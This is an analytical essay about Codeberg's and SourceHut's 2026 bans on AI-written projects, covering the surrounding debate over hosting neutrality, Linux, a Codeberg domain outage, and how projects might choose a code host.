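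On the broad reading, the cryptocurrency clause also comes closer than the AI clause to what マリウス describes, and マリウス minds it more, with good reason. The AI clause restricts only how people make a program. If the student wrote the photo sorter by hand, with exactly the same functions, it could stay, so the clause doesn't suppress any idea or kind of software. The cryptocurrency clause would restrict what a program does, and the developer of an honest wallet could comply only by writing something else.

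SourceHut's 2026 rules ban content made with an LLM's help. They also make software unwelcome if it contains generative AI features or directly enables people to use generative AI. Someone who writes a program by hand to run a small language model on a laptop therefore can't host it there, even if no AI company is involved. Codeberg's clause doesn't cover that program, though the site's informal guidelines might.

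### The next category

According to マリウス, bans of this kind lead to more bans. A host responds to a real problem by banning the unpopular category that people blame for it, and that precedent makes the next ban easier. People who welcomed the first ban might not be consulted about the second.

Codeberg's own record gives this only limited support. Its earlier rules on licences, private storage and disk space followed fairly directly from running a free service for free software on little money, and the last change before the assembly let more projects in. Codeberg had taken political positions before, but in response to harassment, not over a kind of software. When attackers sent abusive emails to its users in 2025, it blamed the extreme right and defended the diversity of its contributors, according to LWN's *Codeberg responds to hate attacks*. The AI and cryptocurrency proposals appeared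 within three days of each other and went to the same assembly, so neither ban could have been an established precedent for the other. Two category bans in one summer are a clear break with the past, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

マリウス's argument has better evidence across hosts, where a ban on one site does seem to make the same ban easier on another. SourceHut banned cryptocurrency projects in 2022, and Codeberg's proposal borrowed SourceHut's reasons. Codeberg then restricted AI-written projects. A month later, SourceHut began its own announcement by mentioning that decision, though it had already been considering limits for some time.

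Four years passed between SourceHut's two bans, and its staff have tried to explain where they would stop. They hold firm views on Palestine, for instance, but don't base rules on them, because they lack the knowledge to do it well and the rules would achieve nothing. They consider themselves experts on software development and free culture, so they feel obliged to act on those subjects. This sets a loose limit, which would count against banning software from a particular country but not against banning programs that show advertisements or track their users.

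Despite its wide discretion, SourceHut had expelled few users when it announced its first category ban, on cryptocurrency projects. DeVault reported at the time that it had banned only two users in its history, apart from spammers, cryptocurrency miners and the like. One had harassed maintainers and ignored emails about it, and the other had advocated the sexual abuse of children.

Codeberg hasn't stated any comparable limit. If a third category becomes unpopular, moderators could exclude it under the reputation clause without asking the members. This is the most likely way for マリウス's fear to come true. Repealing the AI clause wouldn't prevent it, because that clause covers only one category and would be hard to extend to others.

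### The right to choose

Defenders of the vote see Codeberg as a club that lets outsiders use its equipment. The people who pay for the servers may decide what to store on them, and have always turned away some legal software. Defenders argue that friends who run a server together don't owe a stranger an account, and that the stranger can set up the same free software elsewhere. On this view, calling the ban censorship confuses the freedom to publish with a right to use other people's servers.

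This argument is strong enough to establish that Codeberg may exclude AI-written projects, but it doesn't settle whether Codeberg should, because Codeberg has a public mission that a group of friends doesn't have. It asks for donations as a nonprofit and invites the public to use it. In its November 2025 newsletter, it wrote that the annual assembly keeps its affairs "in the hands of its users", although having an account doesn't give a user a vote. People who accepted Codeberg's invitation have no right to stay forever, but they can fairly expect more warning and a better explanation than a stranger asking to use a private server could.

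The two sides also read the mission differently. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues describe Codeberg as "a place for people to collaborate and improve software together", and a program that an agent built for one person doesn't belong in such a place. The bylaws describe a broader mission, which includes "equal opportunities" in access to knowledge and education, and they don't mention how people write free software. Someone who couldn't program before and now publishes a useful tool under a free licence arguably serves that mission. Such newcomers may know nothing about how free software projects work, and a host that turns them away loses a chance to teach them. But the bylaws don't oblige the association to store every free program, so the members could choose the narrower mission.

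Critics have a better argument when they say that the ban works against the founders' own aim of freeing volunteers from commercial platforms, because many of the excluded projects will presumably end up on GitHub. SourceHut suggests to its own users that projects in favour of AI may like what GitHub offers. Ronacher wants GitHub to face real competition, preferably from associations, and each project that Codeberg sends away makes Codeberg a slightly weaker competitor. Codeberg's defenders can answer that a small host with a clear character competes better than a poor copy of GitHub. That may be right if enough people share its values and support it generously.

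### Whether Codeberg is public infrastructure

A duty of neutrality is easier to justify the larger a service is, the harder it is to leave and the fewer substitutes it has. The law usually requires a town's only water company to serve everyone on equal terms, because a household it refused would have nowhere else to go. A town with thirty restaurants can let each of them choose its menu. マリウス uses the phrase "public infrastructure" for GitHub, comparing it to WhatsApp, and objects to the power this gives Microsoft.

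Codeberg is a very small code host. Its 300,000 repositories in November 2025 equal about 0.17% of the more than 180 million, from many forges, that Khosravani and Mockus examined. GitHub gained 36 million developers in 2025, about 180 times as many as Codeberg had accounts. These comparisons are rough, but better data could hardly show that Codeberg has a monopoly like a water company's. Its share is larger among the people it most wants to attract, those who refuse to use a commercial host and can't run a server.

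A project can move its code to another host more easily than its issues and the links that point to it. When CodeMirror, a text editor that developers build into web pages, announced its move from GitHub to its own Forgejo server, the plan was to keep its issue numbers and leave a read-only copy of everything on GitHub so that old links would still work. A project that leaves Codeberg because the moderators object to it can copy its data to another Forgejo site in much the same way. But it may not be able to leave the old copy behind, and then every link to it in manuals, forum posts and other programs would break. Codeberg could avoid most of this disruption by letting departing projects keep a page that points to their new address, which would take up almost no space.

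Excluded projects also have plenty of alternatives for now, including GitHub, other Forgejo sites and their own servers. Running a server means installing updates, making backups and dealing with crawlers, and a rented server is also subject to the rental company's terms of service. If most noncommercial forges copied Codeberg, each would be within its rights, but people who write free software with agents would have to choose between a commercial host and their own server. SourceHut's decision is a step in that direction, though with only two such hosts the market is far from closed.

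By all three measures, Codeberg owes outsiders much less neutrality than GitHub would. The infrastructure argument supports giving users a decent way to move their projects elsewhere, but it does little to support a claim to stay.

### Forking Linux

On 16 July, a week before Codeberg's announcement, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the final say over its kernel, wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects", in a message quoted by Willison (2026). He said anyone who had a problem with that could "do the open-source thing and fork it", meaning start a separate version, or walk away. PC Gamer's *It's not like natural intelligence is always all that great either* reports that the dispute was about Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes to the kernel.

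SourceHut's founder, DeVault (2026), finds this disingenuous. He argues in *AI in Linux* that nobody can realistically fork Linux, because no outside group has the people, money and knowledge to keep up with the largest software project in the world. He therefore thinks critics are right to ask Linux to change before they try to fork it. He also points out that developers who disliked AI could once avoid using it, but are now increasingly expected to respond to its reviews.

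DeVault's argument is persuasive about Linux, and it also helps to judge the complaints about Codeberg. Telling critics they can leave is a good answer only if leaving is practical. Leaving is much easier for a developer whom Codeberg excludes, who can have the same software running on another server within a day, than for a kernel developer who objects to Sashiko and has no other Linux to go to.

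### Art, tool or shared property

Some of the disagreement about hosting is about whether people should write free software with LLMs at all. Torvalds judges LLMs by their results. He wrote that AI is "a tool, just like other tools we use", and he considers its usefulness beyond question. He has used it himself on a fault in a graphics driver. In an August note on the fix, quoted by Willison, he reported that the AI was ready to stop several times but kept adding test code and analysing it when he pushed, so he let it write the description of the change.

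マリウス cites Torvalds against the ban, arguing that if the maintainer of Linux can judge LLMs by what they produce, a "backyard code forge" can too. But Linux maintainers review changes before accepting them, while Codeberg normally reviews nothing before it appears on the site, so judging each project by its quality would take an enormous amount of extra work. Torvalds's view implies at most that a host shouldn't treat AI-written code as bad in itself. The host could still limit disk space or refuse abandoned projects.

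Thom Holwerda of OSNews considers programming a form of artistic expression, like painting or composing, and adds that 70–80% of people in poll after poll are against AI (*Codeberg's programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*, 2026). A reader replied that most people welcome an assistant that finds bugs but still object to AI spam or a data centre next door, so a single figure for or against AI leaves out most of what they think. Polls of the general public are also a poor guide to the views of programmers, most of whom use AI tools at work.

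Holwerda's idea about art is better than his evidence that many people share it. A poetry magazine can refuse machine-written poems, however good they are, because its readers want to know what another person had to say. Some programmers feel this way about code. If Codeberg's members see their site the same way, they don't need to prove that AI-written code is insecure or expensive to store. The comparison suits a clever handwritten game better than a printer driver, which most people install only to print. The reasons the members adopted with the clause don't include this argument.

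DeVault rejects the idea that usefulness alone should decide the matter. In *AI in Linux* he argues that Torvalds has always made political choices, such as releasing the kernel under a copyleft licence so that companies would share their changes. Sashiko mostly relies on Google's Gemini, and he expects AI companies to mention Torvalds's support whenever they lobby governments. He also asks how much carbon dioxide it is acceptable to emit for a better code review. These are fair questions about any tool. They also apply to using an LLM to check handwritten code, which Codeberg's clause and even SourceHut's much stricter rule permit.

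Ronacher agrees that corporate power is a problem, but he thinks LLMs, if people use them well, can help free software take power away from large corporations. For example, one developer with an agent might build a free replacement for an expensive commercial product, a job that used to need a whole team. However, the developer may then depend on a company for the agent, and that company can raise its prices or withdraw the service.

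The free software developer Hong Minhee addressed that weakness in *Histomat of F/OSS*, months before the vote. Hong is happy for AI companies to train models on free code but objects when the resulting models belong to the companies alone. Hong proposes new licences that extend copyleft to models, so that whoever trains on shared code has to share the resulting model. In a post quoting Hong, Ben Werdmuller largely agrees and adds that developers should know about the training and take part in it willingly. He cites Apertus, a fully open multilingual model from the Swiss university ETH, as an early example of what this could look like.

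This is the most constructive proposal in the debate, but a licence can't attach conditions to training if courts decide that training needs no permission. Under EU rules, copyright owners could object to data mining and then permit it for anyone who agrees to publish the model. Owners have no such option in the US where fair use applies.

Codeberg's rules don't distinguish between fully open models and proprietary ones, the distinction that matters most to Hong. A project that consists mostly of code from a fully open model breaks the AI clause just as one written by Claude does. The motion on training data also applies regardless of who would own the resulting model, so people who wanted to build a free model from software hosted on Codeberg would have to do it without the association's help.

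## What the ban means for projects leaving GitHub

A project that Codeberg turns away has plenty of other places to store its code, but far fewer where other developers are likely to find it. Maganti (2026) made this point in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*, nine days after Codeberg's announcement. The rule didn't surprise him, because Codeberg had always presented itself as an alternative with a mission. But many people were disappointed, as though they had lost one of the few plausible replacements for GitHub, and he took this as a sign that there are hardly any.

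### Accounts, habits and discovery

Maganti argues that people already have GitHub accounts, know how the site works and can discover new software there. The stranger who fixed the photo sorter probably had an account before she heard of the program. If the student ran a private server, the stranger would first have to register there and learn how its forge works. Maganti, who has run his own server for years, admits that he probably wouldn't do that to report a small bug on someone else's.

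His point about discovery is weaker, by his own account. He used to find projects when people he followed on GitHub starred (publicly bookmarked) them. GitHub has since redesigned the feed that showed him those stars, and he almost never looks at it now. A project that leaves today may therefore lose less exposure than it would have a few years ago.

Ghostty, a popular terminal program (a window for typing commands), is a good test of the argument. Hashimoto (2026) announced the departure in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub* on 28 April, after using the site daily for 18 years. He had kept a record for a month, and GitHub failures had held up his work almost every day. He planned to move the project gradually, was still talking to several commercial and free software providers, and promised details in the coming months.

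Six months later, Ghostty was still on GitHub. Ghostty's *1.4.0* (2026) release notes, dated 27 October, link there for code, issues and security advisories, and the project doesn't appear to have announced a new host. It also relies on GitHub for the official numbers that identify security flaws, and was still waiting for numbers it had requested weeks earlier.

Maganti sees Ghostty's search for a new host as proof of the gap, since such a prominent project had no obvious default to move to. The long delay fits this view. But Hashimoto blames the infrastructure around Git, such as issues, pull requests and GitHub Actions, rather than a missing community. Ghostty's latest release has changes from 172 contributors, and rebuilding the tests and review process for that many people could easily take months on any host. The vote didn't prompt the search, which began three months earlier. Zig's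 move to Codeberg shows that a large project can leave GitHub if it wants to badly enough.

### Arrivals and departures

There seem to be no published totals for Codeberg's repositories, members or donations since the vote, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban has increased or reduced its support. Even totals might not show this, because ordinary growth could hide any departures. A thousand projects leaving over the ban would be about 0.3% of the 300,000 repositories Codeberg had in November 2025.

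The known departures from Codeberg are small. Sudhanshu K reports that the Helium browser project removed only mirrors when it left in August. Mirrors are extra copies of repositories developed elsewhere, so Helium had no issues or discussions to move. Its developers could carry on as before, but people who avoid GitHub lost a place to download the code.

Other projects still moved to Codeberg after the vote. A developer set up the shared space for Haskell projects, and the maintainers of GHCup, a program that installs Haskell's tools, moved their repository there. A graphical version of the installer followed. In *Haskell on Codeberg*, the developer described the space as a counterpart to Haskell's organisation on GitHub, for people who want to leave that "increasingly unstable platform".

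The founder also warned that Codeberg "isn't the right home for all projects" because of its rules on AI and cryptocurrency. A language community that wants to leave GitHub together can't take its mostly AI-written projects to Codeberg, so it will end up on at least two sites. One reader replied only, "More fragmentation, yay." Another, who dislikes GitHub, planned to run automatic tests on a private server but keep issues on a public forge, so that people could report bugs easily without the reader having to open the private server to sign-ups. This plan is an example of Maganti's argument in practice.

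Codeberg's technical problems also put some people off. One participant described the site as "barely breathing at times". Another tried to search GHCup's issues and got a message that Codeberg was refusing searches because of too many requests. The search worked after registration, and a third participant pointed out that GitHub also restricts visitors who aren't logged in. The restriction does little harm to regular contributors, but it will turn away some people who only want to check whether anyone has already reported their bug.

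### The outage in November

On 18 November 2026, Codeberg disappeared from the internet for several hours. Codeberg (2026) wrote that the domain codeberg.org had "entirely disappeared" from its account with NameSilo, the company through which it rents the name (its registrar). Codeberg hadn't forgotten to renew the domain and found no suspicious logins. OpenNET's *Домен Git-хостинга Codeberg заблокирован регистратором* (2026) reports that Codeberg had paid for the domain until July 2028 and received no warning.

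NameSilo had put the domain on "clientHold". This status removes a name from the DNS, the directory browsers and Git use to find servers. The servers can keep running, but they can't be found under that name. Linuxiac's *Codeberg Domain Suspended by NameSilo, Disrupting Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that the suspension also affected cloning, fetching and pushing code. Codeberg considered switching to its second domain, codeberg.eu, but gave up the idea. Its software would have needed a lot of work to support two domains, two-factor logins were a problem, and every developer would have had to change the address stored in their local copies.

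NameSilo restored the domain the same day without an official explanation. Two days later, heise online's *GitHub-Alternative gesperrt* (2026) reported that the cause was apparently an email from the United States. The early reports didn't link the suspension to the AI rule.

The outage matters to anyone who chooses Codeberg for its independence. No company can buy the association, but a single registrar could take its site offline without notice. A private server usually needs a domain too, so it has the same weakness. A project can protect itself better by keeping a second copy on another host, so people can at least get the code while the first host is down.

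In their coverage of the outage, four months after the vote, OpenNET and Linuxiac listed Zig, Gentoo, Guix, Libreboot and OpenRGB among the projects on Codeberg. This suggests that the ban hadn't driven away Codeberg's best-known projects, though Zig and Gentoo ban AI contributions themselves and so had no reason to leave over the new rule.

### SourceHut's stricter rule

Projects that want a noncommercial host have fewer options since SourceHut announced its own rule on 27 August. The rule applies to new projects from 10 September and prohibits "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" or other generative AI, so it covers pictures, bug reports and emails as well as code.

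The word "original" creates an exception for mirrors of major projects with looser AI rules. SourceHut gives the example of Linux, whose developers can keep personal copies of the kernel on the site and prepare changes in them. A team responsible for one part of the kernel can also host its code and mailing lists there if it has a suitable AI policy. But Linux as a whole couldn't use SourceHut as its main host, because the project accepts AI-assisted code.

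| Point | Codeberg | SourceHut |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Prohibits projects that consist mostly of AI-written code | Prohibits original code written with any AI assistance |
| Bug reports, emails and pictures | Not in the clause | Also prohibited if made with AI |
| Using AI privately to review code or ask questions | Allowed | Discouraged but allowed |
| Handwritten software with generative AI features | Allowed by the clause, less certain under the informal guidelines | Not welcome |
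| Mirrors | No exception | Allowed for major projects with looser rules |
| Existing projects | No exception in the clause, though the guidelines protect many older ones | May stay if future work follows the rule |
| Time to leave | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline, but owners should have a plan as soon as possible |
| Detection | Little automatic scanning | No detection tools and no search for hidden AI use |
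| Dishonesty about AI use | No specific penalty announced | Account suspension if discovered |

SourceHut's rule is mostly about what people do from now on, while Codeberg's is about what a project contains. Suppose agents wrote 90% of a program and its owner decides to stop using them. The program can stay on SourceHut if it is already there, but on Codeberg it would still break the clause until people had replaced a large part of the code. Codeberg permits a handwritten program that accepts one AI-assisted fix a month, but SourceHut doesn't.

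SourceHut's version is easier to follow. Ronacher can't give an AI percentage for his projects, but he surely knows whether he has used an agent on them. He would have preferred a harsher rule, but it would exclude more of his work. SourceHut has also promised to act against users who shame or harass others for past AI use, and Codeberg could usefully do the same.

SourceHut relies on an honour system, as it already does when users choose what they can afford to pay. A user who lies about income costs it a few euros, but undeclared AI code can end up in programs whose other contributors chose the site to avoid AI. Those contributors have to trust each other as well as the owner. The wording is clearer, but SourceHut will still consider exceptions case by case.

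### The remaining hosts

The table compares five options for projects that don't fit these rules or don't want to depend on them.

| Host | AI-written code | Cost | What a contributor needs | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Allowed | Free for public projects | An account that most developers already have | Long established, with frequent failures in 2026 |
| GitLab | Allowed | Free plan with limits | A separate account | Long established |
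| Own Forgejo server | The owner decides | A server, a domain and the owner's time | A new account, or an existing one from another site if the owner allows it | Established software with regular releases |
| Radicle | No central host to forbid it | Free software, but somebody has to keep a copy online | A program to install | Too immature for public projects, according to Maganti |
| Entire | Designed for it | Hard to predict for a new company | Probably a new account | Unveiled in October 2026 |

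GitHub remains the easiest place to attract contributors, even though the service has got worse. Maganti complains that pages fail to load, notifications are unreliable and large pull requests are painfully slow to review. He is frustrated that GitHub promotes Copilot everywhere, because an agent that writes more code doesn't help people who already struggle to review it. He considers GitLab capable but even more corporate than GitHub, and thinks people are less likely to stumble across projects there.

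Anyone who runs a Forgejo server can set its AI rules. Forgejo (2026) released version 17.0 on 15 October, with two changes that help projects from GitHub. Links in a project's documents now start from the top of the repository, as they do on other forges, so fewer of them break after a move. Forgejo also now reads the file in which many projects list their donation pages and displays a "Donate" button. But the update replaces some of the automatic messages that Forgejo sends to other programs, and administrators have to adapt those connections by hand.

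A private server is still isolated. Forgejo's developers hope to change this through federation, in which separate servers exchange messages. Someone with an account on one server could then report a bug on another, just as people with different email providers can write to each other. This would solve a large part of the problem Maganti describes. He finds the project promising but says it has been in development for quite some time and is still experimental.

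As a simpler solution for now, CodeMirror's maintainer lets visitors to the project's own server sign in with a GitHub or Codeberg account, so they don't need another password. They still have to find the server, and anyone who loses their GitHub account may also lose this way of signing in.

Federation might not spread people out evenly either. One participant in the Haskell discussion recalled that many people left the big social networks for Mastodon, a federated network, and then crowded onto its largest server. Another replied that only 16 of the 123 people they followed (13%) were on that server, which suggests that this person's contacts, at least, were fairly well spread out.

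Radicle goes further by having no central server. Users' computers pass each other copies of a repository, along with its issues and proposed changes, so no single host can exclude a project. Anyone can read the code through a website, but Maganti objects that people must install a program before they can contribute. The stranger with the photo sorter is even less likely to do that than to register on another site.

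Entire, founded by former GitHub head Thomas Dohmke, takes the opposite position from Codeberg and builds its service around agents. Its premise is that pull requests suit agents badly because agents write, review and revise code so quickly, according to InfoQ's *Entire's Git Forge Rethinks Git Collaboration for Coding Agents* (2026). Kelly's *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke's startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative* (2026) reports that each developer gets a dedicated server that works with Git. The company says pushing code to it is up to 89 times faster than pushing to GitHub.

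That speed would hardly help a single developer. If a push takes four seconds, the developer who pushes fifty times a day waits just over three minutes in total, while the builds for ten platforms take 33 hours of machine time. Faster pushes matter more to a company with hundreds of agents working at once. Entire is also a commercial startup, so people who left GitHub because its founders sold it to Microsoft have little reason to expect more certainty there.

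### What moves and what stays behind

Git makes the code easy to move, but how easily everything else moves depends on the two hosts. When CodeMirror moved to its own Forgejo server, people who had subscribed to an issue on GitHub had to subscribe again on the new site. The maintainer also needed a new way to run the tests. Most of the repositories moved within a day, but an old one with many issues took longer because GitHub limits how fast anyone can copy them.

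Every contributor then has to change the repository address in their local copy. A participant in CodeMirror's discussion posted a short script that does this for all the project's repositories at once. Stars and followers stay on GitHub, so they no longer help people find the project's active development.

Donations can be harder to move. GitHub Sponsors, which lets users support a project through the site, provided a large part of the Zig Software Foundation's donation income. The foundation came to see this as a liability and asked its donors to switch to Every.org, a nonprofit service. It also ended the rewards for donating through GitHub, such as a mention on Zig's home page. Some donors will probably never switch, so a project that pays developers from this income should arrange an alternative before it leaves.

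A user asked CodeMirror's maintainer whether one person's server was riskier than a large platform. He replied that local copies and the published packages would keep working if the server failed, so people might have to wait a day to report a bug. He also expected to do better than GitHub had recently. That's a sensible answer for a library with one maintainer, but it would reassure Ghostty's contributors much less, because they need to review each other's work every day.

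Projects that leave SourceHut can export their data with a program called hut. Another SourceHut server can import nearly all of it, but other forges can use only part. Forgejo, for example, can import the repositories, but the mailing list archives need separate software.

### Choosing a host

If the student wrote the photo sorter by hand, Codeberg is a good choice. It's free, its AI rule doesn't affect the program, and the student doesn't have to look after a server. The student should keep a read-only copy on GitHub as a backup and so that people can still find the program. SourceHut would also accept it, but a single AI-assisted fix from a stranger would break its rules, and the student might not notice. Codeberg is therefore safer for maintainers who want outside contributions but can't check how people wrote them.

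The choice is harder for an established project that uses AI. The old project with 80,000 handwritten lines and 30,000 from agents could probably move to Codeberg, because the informal guidelines protect projects with a long history. But if AI's share later passed half, the project might have to move again. Developing elsewhere and keeping a copy on Codeberg wouldn't avoid the ban, because the clause has no exception for mirrors.

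SourceHut is an even worse fit. It promises not to punish projects already there for past AI use, but it doesn't clearly extend this promise to newcomers. Even if the maintainers stopped using agents, they would still bring 30,000 lines of LLM-written code, so they should ask for an exception before moving. Maintainers who want to keep using agents are better off running their own Forgejo server, provided somebody is willing to maintain it for years. If nobody is, staying on GitHub is less trouble than moving twice.

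A new application that agents wrote almost entirely can't go to Codeberg or SourceHut, but it has no old issues, links or contributors to lose, so its developer can start on any other host and move later. GitHub is the obvious choice if the developer wants to find users without paying for hosting. On a private server, the builds that take 33 hours a day would need at least two machines, which would soon give the developer a reason to run fewer builds.

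A developer who uses agents but refuses commercial hosts has the fewest options. They can run their own server or look for a Forgejo site whose operators accept AI-written code. SourceHut points to a public list of Forgejo sites for projects that have to leave. Before uploading anything, the developer should ask the operators what their AI policy is and how much notice they would give if they changed it.
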